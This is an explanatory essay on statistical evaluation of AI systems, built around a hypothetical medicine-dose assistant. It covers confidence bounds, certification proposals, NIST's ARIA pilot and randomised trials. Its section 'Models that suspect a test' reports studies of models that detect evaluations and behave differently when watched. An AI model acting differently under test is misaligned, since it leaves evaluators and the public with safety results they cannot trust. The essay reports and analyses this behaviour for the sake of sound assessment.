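The simplest test allows no failures. Suppose the system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails 1 time in 100 would pass all of 100 trials about 37% of the time, so passing them leaves that failure rate quite plausible. It would pass all of 299 trials slightly less than 5% of the time.

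The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would be just improbable enough to rule that rate out. At confidence level $c$, this means setting the probability of a clean test equal to $1-c$ and solving for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 1-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-(1-c)^{1/n}$$

According to Srivastava, it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 1 in 10 with 95% confidence, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

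The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that the assistant meets the requirement. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, it would pass a test with 2,995 trials at most 5% of the time. An assistant that gave no excessive doses in the test could still be giving close to 100 a year in use.

The result also applies only to the population of questions as a whole. About 5% of the public's dose questions concern children, so a random sample of 2,995 would contain about 150 such questions. If the assistant answered all 150 correctly, the upper bound for children would be about 1 in 50. Testing a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 for children requires 2,995 questions about children.

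### Passing bad systems and failing good ones

Suppose the assessor runs 3,000 trials and finds 3 excessive doses. The observed rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, which looks like a pass. When there are $k$ failures, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 1-c$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. For 3 failures in 3,000 trials the bound is about 0.0026, because a system with that failure rate would still have 3 or fewer failures 5% of the time. The trials therefore don't show that the assistant meets the requirement. They don't show that it breaks the requirement either, since a true rate well below 1 in 1,000 could easily produce 3 failures. Srivastava would call the claim "unresolved" and reserve "refuted" for cases where the evidence shows a violation.

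The zero-failure test can easily reject a good system. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.0005, half of what the tolerance allows, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure, so the test would reject it nearly four times out of five. A longer test that allows a few failures gives good systems a better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones. The table gives the chance of passing for four tests, each designed for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

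| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 2,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 7,752 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 5% | 76% | over 99% |

The assessor could use fewer trials by accepting less confidence. At 80% confidence, 1,609 clean trials are enough, and the system with half the tolerated rate would pass 45% of the time. But a system exactly at the tolerance would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%. With a fixed number of trials, any change that passes more good systems also passes more bad ones. Wrongly passing a system harms the public, while wrongly failing one harms its maker, as well as patients if a useful system stays off the market.

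Makers can improve their chances by building systems that fail much less often than the tolerance allows. To have a 95% chance of passing the zero-failure test, the assistant would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

### Why repeats count for less

Realistic test questions are expensive to collect, so an assessor might take 300 of them and run each one 10 times. If all 3,000 answers were correct, the formula would appear to give a bound just below 1 in 1,000. But the formula assumes independent trials, and answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

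Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-prompt correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 when one answer's failure gives no information about the next answer to the same question, and 1 when all the answers to a question succeed or fail together. In terms of Wang's division of the variance, $\rho$ is the share that comes from differences between questions. If an assessor runs $k$ questions $m$ times each, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average is

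$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 300 questions, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 3,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 545 independent trials. If they were all clean, the upper bound would be roughly 0.0055, more than five times the tolerance. The conversion is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for this bound. More repeats would hardly help, because at the same correlation 300 questions can never count as more than 600 independent trials, however many times the assessor runs each one.

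A test with no failures also can't show how correlated repeated answers to the same question are, because the assessor needs some failures to see whether they cluster. It is safest to assume full correlation and count each question once. Repeats are still useful for finding questions that the assistant usually answers safely but occasionally answers dangerously. However, asking 2,995 different questions once each gives a better bound than asking 300 questions ten times each.

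Failures on different questions can also be related. If the 2,995 questions cover only 40 medicines, and the assistant's errors come from misunderstanding particular medicines, the test may provide much less evidence than 2,995 independent trials. The assessor should draw questions from the full range of medicines that people ask about and check whether failures cluster by medicine.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on such problems in February 2026. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports NIST's view that common practices often rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty adequately. The guidance itself, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applies generalised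 linear mixed models to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In a simple model of this kind, the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's ability and on the difficulty of the question:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a - d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a correct answer to question $i$, $a$ is the system's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty, which the model treats as a random draw from a wider population of questions. Fitting the model estimates each question's difficulty and how much of the variance comes from each source. This works well for a benchmark on which systems get many questions wrong. A dose test with three failures, or none, has too few errors to fit such a model, so the assessor has to count questions instead.

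NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

### Failures too rare for testing to rule out

A system can pass a test and still be likely to fail later. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability that the next $m$ will also have no failures is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 2,995 will also have none is about 50%, and the chance that a year's 100,000 dose answers will include no excessive dose is about 3%.

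For the most dangerous systems, testing cannot come close to demonstrating the reliability that society expects. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Even then, a test that stopped at the first failure would be very likely to reject a good system or accept a bad one.

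Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one fault and 0.0008 after they had removed six. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

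Adding a second system as a check doesn't avoid the problem. If two systems each miss an excessive dose 1 time in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1 time in a million. But Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Srivastava notes that without that assumption, the joint failure rate could be as high as the lower of the two separate rates, here 1 in 1,000. For example, two language models trained on much of the same text could well misread the same drug name.

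Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. The medicine assistant is more like these systems than like flight software, because its maker can run thousands of conversations at once. Testing is limited instead by the supply of questions and graders. To show that the rate of excessive doses is below 1 in a million, the maker would need about 3 million trials without an excessive dose, which is as many dose questions as the public asks in 30 years. A computer could write the questions, but the result would then apply to those questions rather than the public's.

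Other specialists in software reliability share this caution. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability one can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of what anyone can establish about software that needs ultra-high dependability. It also quotes IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics. One part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for systems at the most demanding safety level, even though another part recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

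A maker who has to show a rate far below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs other evidence. Some of it could come from a conventional program that blocks the assistant from giving doses above the labelled maximum, since engineers can inspect the program's logic line by line. They would still have to test how reliably the program identifies the dose in the assistant's sentences.

### A proposal to certify failure rates

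*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by their failure rates before release. This would supply the numerical limits that the AI Act leaves out and a way to check them. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure rate and the input domain, meaning the range of variation in wording, format or sensor noise that the system must handle. The developer would then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate using two existing statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA. The system would get its certificate only if the bound was within the limit, and it would have to pass again after any material change.

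RoMA starts with one input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong label for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them to fit one if necessary. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system chooses a wrong label when its score reaches 0.5. That threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and about 1 score in 740 in a normal distribution lies beyond it. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

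RoMA can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the sample, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. An authority that required a failure rate of 1 in a billion would be relying on the curve about six standard deviations out, where a sample of a few thousand scores has no data to check it against. The normality check cannot rule out a poor fit there, because scores can follow a bell curve closely in the middle and depart from it at the edge.

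When researchers altered random characters in text to imitate typing errors, the language models' scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after transformation. Levy and Perl emphasise that the estimates remained close to exact counts, with a robustness of 94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the assistant's entire tolerance of 0.1 points. In a separate comparison on small aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA is fast, but it doesn't show that RoMA is accurate at very low rates.

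When the scores do not fit, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until they do, and stating which inputs the certificate leaves out. For instance, a developer might certify a language model against substituted synonyms instead of typing errors. The scores might then fit, but people who ask about medicines on their phones do make typing errors, which the certificate would not cover. Levy and Perl warn that a badly chosen domain could produce a certificate for the wrong thing.

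gRoMA also begins only with inputs that the system already classifies correctly. If a braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian in a clear, unaltered photograph, the method drops that photograph from the calculation. The result measures how stable the correct answers are, and a regulator would need a separate test for how often the system is wrong to begin with.

RoMA does not measure resistance to attack, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it does. It alters inputs at random, an approach modeled on mechanical faults in aviation. Someone who wants the medicine assistant's help in abusing a drug will keep rewording the request until something works. That person may need only an afternoon to find a weakness that random changes would hit once in a million tries.

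The margin of error causes a practical problem as well. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions but gives wide margins. For $n$ independent trials it adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-c)\big)}{2n}}$$

to the observed rate. With no failures at all, bounding a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million trials, compared with 2,995 under the exact formula. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a limit of 1 failure in a billion per hour. They say that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance but do not give the figure. At their chosen confidence of 99%, Hoeffding's inequality requires more than two billion billion images, even before anyone converts a limit per hour into a limit per image. They report no test results for the braking system.

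The first half of the proposal is stronger than the second. If an authority publishes a limit and an input domain before testing, the developer cannot adjust either one afterwards, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. Neither benefit depends on RoMA. For the medicine assistant, which writes sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, an assessor could count the excessive doses and apply the exact formula.

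### Questions and versions that the test did not cover

Every bound depends on a fair sample of questions, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes that kept the meaning the same. If a test asks each question in only one carefully written form, it measures the failure rate only for questions written that way. The assessor should use people's own words, including their spelling mistakes, so that the wording varies as it does in real questions.

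Before release, users have not yet asked the assistant any questions that the assessor could sample. The assessor might use questions from a pharmacists' telephone helpline instead, but the share about children might differ, because parents might prefer to ask a pharmacist about a child or might be less likely to phone at night. Suppose that all the excessive doses go to children, as in the earlier example, and that children account for 5% of real dose questions but only 1% of the test. The assistant's failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 in real use but 1 in 5,000 in the test, and its chance of passing with no failures is 55% instead of 5%. Larger samples from the same helpline would not correct this. The assessor would have to find out what share of real questions concern children and weight the results accordingly.

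The result also applies only to the version that the assessor froze. If the maker updated the assistant as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, about five times a year, a full retest after each update would take almost 15,000 questions annually. The questions should be new each time, because a maker who has seen the old ones can fix the assistant's answers to them without improving its other answers.

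Srivastava proposes limiting the work by attaching to each test result a list of the components it depends on and how heavily it depends on each. A major change to a critical component, such as the model, would invalidate the result, a minor change would require a new test, and a patch would require someone to review whether the result still held. A change to a component that hardly matters to the result would require little or no action. The scheme relies on the maker to classify changes honestly, and it does not yet handle a long series of patches that add up to a major change.

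### Models that suspect a test

An assessor can sample questions perfectly and still get a misleading result if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has also found the problem growing more serious. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

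A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not by itself invalidate the test, since the model might still behave as usual. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model, which examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An assessor would need to know both to correct a failure rate.

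*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and looked for signs in their written reasoning that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test, compared with 39% when it did not. Two other models with downloadable weights differed in the same direction. This does not prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because the most obvious dangers may both look like tests and be the easiest to avoid. In one case, a model asked to pour a liquid reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be the right answer, but decided that it was probably expected to do the task and poured the liquid.

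Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, altering awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. A third found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

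Assessors therefore cannot apply a standard correction. Suppose the medicine assistant treated every test question as a possible test, but no real question, and that its failure rates in the two cases differed by the same ratio as DeepSeek's. To show that the failure rate in real use is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to show that the rate in tests is below about 0.0006, which takes roughly 4,900 trials without a failure. A larger difference would require more trials. Without an estimate of the difference, no number of trials would be enough, because a confidence bound accounts for chance in the sample but not for a system that behaves differently outside it.

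The assessor can at least make the test harder to recognise by writing questions the way real users do, leaving them half-finished, misspelling the name of the medicine and omitting the child's weight. A neatly written question that gives the child's exact age and weight and asks for a single number looks like an exam. After release, the assessor can grade a random sample of real answers by the same rule and compare their failure rate with the test's failure rate.

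## Trials with people before release

The medicine assistant could pass every dose test and still injure 100 people a year through delayed care. To find such injuries before release, an assessor has to run a trial in which people use the assistant. Tests with fixed prompts don't show what people choose to ask or leave out, whether they misread the answer, or whether they act on it.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients how urgently they need care, gives an example of an answer that is sound but hard to use. The chatbot needs more information from a dizzy user but asks for it only at the end of its answer, where the user may well miss the request. *CARE-Bench* also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, which recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely treat at home. The test used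 written case descriptions, so these figures describe the advice and not what patients did with it.

### What people do with a model's knowledge

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how well a model's accuracy on its own predicts the accuracy of the people who use it. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark and asked GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b each question 50 times. They then gave the same questions to paid online workers, who could talk to one of the models however they liked and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

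When the models worked alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. When people used them, the gap was only 5 to 9 points. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Users often left out details that the benchmark would have supplied, which made the answers worse. But they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

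An assessor can't allow for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.45 between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy on the same question. If the two had really been the same, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. Chang and colleagues also used a language model to imitate users, and its predictions became considerably more accurate after they trained it on some of the real conversations. A maker could use such a simulator to screen early versions cheaply, but would still need real users to train and check the simulator.

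A randomised trial at the University of Oxford found a larger gap in medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used their usual sources. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, in 56.3%. People using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without them. The models in both studies are now old, so the gap may have changed, and an assessor can find out only by running a new trial.

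### The ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme puts the same application through scripted tests, deliberate attacks and ordinary use by people. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each was a chatbot built for at least one of three scenarios. The scenarios are harmless substitutes for risks that NIST could not test directly (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*).

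| Scenario | What the application must do | The risk it represents |
|---|---|---|
| **TV Spoilers** | Discuss a television series without giving away the plot | Release of private data, intellectual property or dangerous material |
| **Meal Planner** | Suit recipes to the user's diet, allergies and preferences | Worse performance for some groups of users |
| **Pathfinder** | Give accurate travel information | False statements made with confidence |

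Model testing uses a script to check whether the application has the abilities and safeguards that its maker claims. The Meal Planner script starts with a request for a Fourth of July menu of hamburgers and hot dogs, followed by requests for versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, testers try to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. An application also breaks the rules if it withholds information that it should give, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

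In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary purpose. The volunteers in the Meal Planner scenario planned a meal around their own restrictions or preferences and kept using the application until they felt they had what they needed. They then answered a questionnaire about how accurate and complete the information was, whether any of it conflicted with their restrictions, and how likely they were to cook the meal. Trained annotators separately read and judged the conversations.

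With both judgements, an assessor can measure the difference between what a user saw and what the user noticed, which Schwartz and colleagues call the exposure-perception gap. For the medicine assistant, this measurement would identify users who were shown an excessive dose and rated the answer accurate. They are in more danger than users who doubted the answer, because they have no reason to check the packet. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that human testers can help reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

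### How ARIA scores an application

ARIA combines its results in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The bottom level contains the individual answers from annotators and testers, which NIST converts to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the riskiest. The next level summarises the answers to each question across conversations. Above that, one score summarises the annotators' answers and another summarises the testers' answers, and the average of the two is the score for each kind of test. Model testing has only an annotators' score, since no person holds the conversation. The overall score at the top is the highest of the three test scores.

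In the Meal Planner field test, for example, annotators' judgements came to 3.56 and the testers' own ratings to 2.03, so the field-test score was 2.80. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives the scores for three applications:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
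| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The travel planner looked riskier in field testing, when people used it, than in scripted model testing, while the meal planner looked much less risky. Part of the difference could come from the extra questions in field testing, but the averages for the five questions that annotators answered about both kinds of test differ in the same directions. They rise from 0.72 in model testing to 2.13 in field testing for the travel planner and fall from 6.30 to 2.84 for the meal planner.

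Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, which would make the low field-test score falsely reassuring. The application may handle scripted prompts poorly. Or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals, which would make the high model-test score a false alarm. Users missing problems cannot be the whole explanation, because the annotators' field-test score is also well below 6.30.

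Taking the highest score is cautious, but it means the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from a short script about hamburgers and hot dogs, and no result from the field test could have lowered it. Readers can at least see this in a tree, because every branch has its own score. Someone who saw only the overall score might think that people had found the meal planner risky to use.

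None of these figures estimates harm. The scores mix dangerous faults with irritating ones, and in all three field tests the highest score on any question was about 7.4, for irrelevant or superfluous information. The meal planner scored only 2.50 for breaking its rules, though a broken rule could mean nuts in a recipe for someone with an allergy. Testers said whether they would cook a meal, but nobody recorded whether they did or whether it made them ill. In 111 of their 964 initial judgements, even the trained annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule.

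The samples were also small. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated conversations, and they calculate no margins of error. NIST warns that the applications' scores cannot be meaningfully compared, because each application did a different task. The evaluation plan also rules out using ARIA for certification. The pilot is most useful as a demonstration of method, and in September 2026 NIST followed it with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

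### Comparing people with and without the system

ARIA's field testers all used an AI application, so the pilot cannot show how they would have fared without one. A randomised trial can show this because the assessor assigns people by chance to a group that gets access or to a control group that does not, and then compares the two groups' outcomes. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not would be much less reliable. In education, as Bartanen (2026) observes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, an instructor's choices about AI are correlated with the instructor, the institution and the course.

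Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran such a trial at a large public hospital in China over a month and more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot gave cautious advice, for instance attaching warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

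An assessor who graded the chatbot's answers might have approved of every warning without predicting that doctors would prescribe less. Chen and colleagues also randomized which doctors would see any chatbot users, so they could check whether those doctors began to treat their other patients differently, and found no sign of it. The trial therefore gives good evidence about what the chatbot changed, but not about whether patients were better off. Some of the prescriptions that doctors didn't write may have been unnecessary and others needed, and Chen and colleagues decline to say which effect was larger.

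Trials of AI tutors have given conflicting results. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, released October 2026) studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students' activity in the university's online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The tutor may have replaced study that helped students more, and a benchmark of its explanations would not have revealed this.

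The evidence is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 2,379 students. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students who share an instructor also tend to do well or badly together. With about 79 students per instructor, a correlation of 0.05 between their results would make the sample equivalent to about 485 independent students.

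Other AI tutors have helped students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters and found that students learned more with AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *One Click Away* (2026), by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who practised mathematics on the Khan Academy website with access to its AI tutor gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but they seldom used the tutor, and practising there without it produced similar gains.

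*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two trials of AI tutors by one researcher. A little AI-supported practice seemed to help struggling middle-school students, while an AI assistant hurt college students' grades. These results do not have to contradict each other, because the tutors, the students and the activities the tutors replaced all differed. A trial tests a configured system in one setting, so the maker of the medicine assistant could not rely on a successful trial of another company's assistant, or of its own assistant with pharmacists as users.

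### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5 in 10,000 people who have a question about a medicine suffer an injury soon afterwards even without the assistant. If the assistant adds the 100 injuries a year from delayed care among its 2,000,000 questioners and prevents none, the rate rises to 5.5 in 10,000. A trial to detect this rise would need, in each of its two groups,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

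people, where $p_1$ is the rate without the assistant and $p_2$ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number grows very quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the difference squared.

| What the trial counts | Without the assistant | With the assistant | People in each group |
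|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, at the expected rate | 5 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 10,000 | 3.3 million |
| Injuries, at the tolerance of 10 added a year | 5 in 10,000 | 5.05 in 10,000 | 315 million |
| Wrong decisions to wait | 5% | 7% | 2,200 |

A maker can recruit 2,200 people for each group before release, but not 3.3 million, so the trial would count something more common than injuries. A measure used in place of the outcome people care about is called a surrogate outcome. In this trial the surrogate is a wrong decision to wait, meaning that someone decides to stay at home when a panel of doctors, who don't know which group the person was in, would have advised seeing a doctor promptly.

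These numbers hold only if everyone in the group with access uses the assistant. In the Chinese hospital trial, only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the same happened here, a rise from 5% to 7% among users would appear as a rise from 5% to 5.34% in the whole group, and the trial would need about 67,000 people in each group instead of 2,200. Dropping the people who ignored the offer would bias the comparison, because nobody knows which members of the control group would have ignored it.

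Chen and colleagues therefore report both the effect of being offered the chatbot and an estimate of the effect of using it. They estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 percentage points among patients who used it. They get this figure by dividing the 4.6-point effect of the offer by the share of patients who accepted it, 17%, assuming that the offer had no effect on those who ignored it. The maker of the medicine assistant could avoid most of the problem by recruiting people who already want to ask a question and giving half of them the assistant at that moment.

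A trial that finds no difference may still not rule out an unacceptable increase in injuries. If exactly 5% of each group of 2,200 wrongly decided to wait, the upper confidence bound on the increase would still be about 1.1 percentage points. An increase that large would mean around 21,600 extra wrong decisions a year across 2,000,000 questioners. If 1 in 400 of those decisions led to an injury, there would be 54 added injuries a year, more than five times the tolerance of 10. Lowering the bound to 10 injuries would take about 64,000 people in each group, even if the two groups again did equally well.

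### When a surrogate misleads

The figure of 1 in 400 connects the surrogate to the harm. It follows from the example's numbers, since a rise from 5% to 7% means 40,000 extra wrong decisions a year and the assistant is assumed to cause 100 injuries through delayed care. In practice, an assessor would have to estimate the figure from patients' medical records, which mostly describe people who decided to wait without an assistant's help.

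A wrong decision made with the assistant may be more or less dangerous than one made without it. Suppose the assistant tells everyone who stays at home which symptoms mean they should see a doctor, and this halves the risk of injury from wrongly staying at home, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800. Then 100,000 wrong decisions without the assistant would cause 250 injuries, while 140,000 with it would cause 175. The surrogate, wrong decisions, would get worse even though injuries fell. If the assistant instead kept reassuring people as their symptoms developed, each wrong decision might become more dangerous, and the surrogate would understate the harm.

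A surrogate also misses any harm that occurs without changing it. Counting decisions to wait doesn't measure excessive doses, and an assistant that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would score very well. The trial should also count unnecessary visits and record how serious each case was, because 40,000 people waiting too long with chest pain would suffer more harm than 40,000 with a sprained wrist.

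In education, a measure can improve while the outcome gets worse. Liu and colleagues cite research in which access to general-purpose AI improved students' work on a task while they had its help, but left them doing worse when they later worked alone. If a trial had graded only the assisted work, the tool would have passed despite harming learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, avoids this problem by testing students a week after they practised, on material they had practised and material they had not.

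Measures of how people feel about a system, or how much they use it, are easy to collect but unreliable. In the trial at 19 universities, learning improved but course activity and satisfaction did not change. At the Chinese hospital, patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. They may have stayed away because they had recovered, or only because they had become less willing to seek care there.

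*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots in the Google Health App. People who used either of the two designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment more often felt ready and confident about what to ask than those who used the third, and clinicians judged their conversations more comprehensive. Participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their appointments went better.

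An assessor can reasonably reject a system based on a surrogate. If an assistant leads many more people to wrongly decide to stay at home with chest pain, its maker should fix it without waiting for injuries. Approving a system this way takes more evidence, because the assessor must also show that the surrogate predicts the harm and that the system causes no other harm that the surrogate misses.

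### How long trials last, who joins them and what they risk

Many trials are too short to show what happens once people get used to a system. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students, who studied for only 25 minutes. A tutor that helps for 25 minutes may still lead students to skip their reading over a whole term. First-time users of the medicine assistant may check its answers against the packet, then stop after it has been right twenty times.

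ARIA could not have detected such a change, because its rules prohibited applications from adapting to a user between sessions, and its volunteers had little time to form habits. Chen and colleagues followed their patients for some months after the trial and found two results that they would have missed if the trial had ended with the appointment. The fall in prescriptions faded, but patients who had been offered the chatbot continued to have more diagnostic tests, by 1.6 percentage points.

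Volunteers also differ from the public. ARIA's field testers were US federal government employees, and *ChatBench* recruited people who take online studies for money. Chen and colleagues offered the chatbot to patients at random, but those who accepted were more often young, male, employed or new to the hospital. The estimated effect of using the chatbot applies to people like them, and older patients with several illnesses might have responded differently.

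The people most likely to misunderstand the medicine assistant's answers may be the least likely to volunteer for a trial. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy, meaning they had difficulty with anything beyond simple health information. The maker should deliberately recruit such people, along with parents asking about children, and report their results separately. This is expensive because the 2,200 people in each group are enough for only one comparison, and detecting the same rise among parents alone would take another 2,200 parents in each group.

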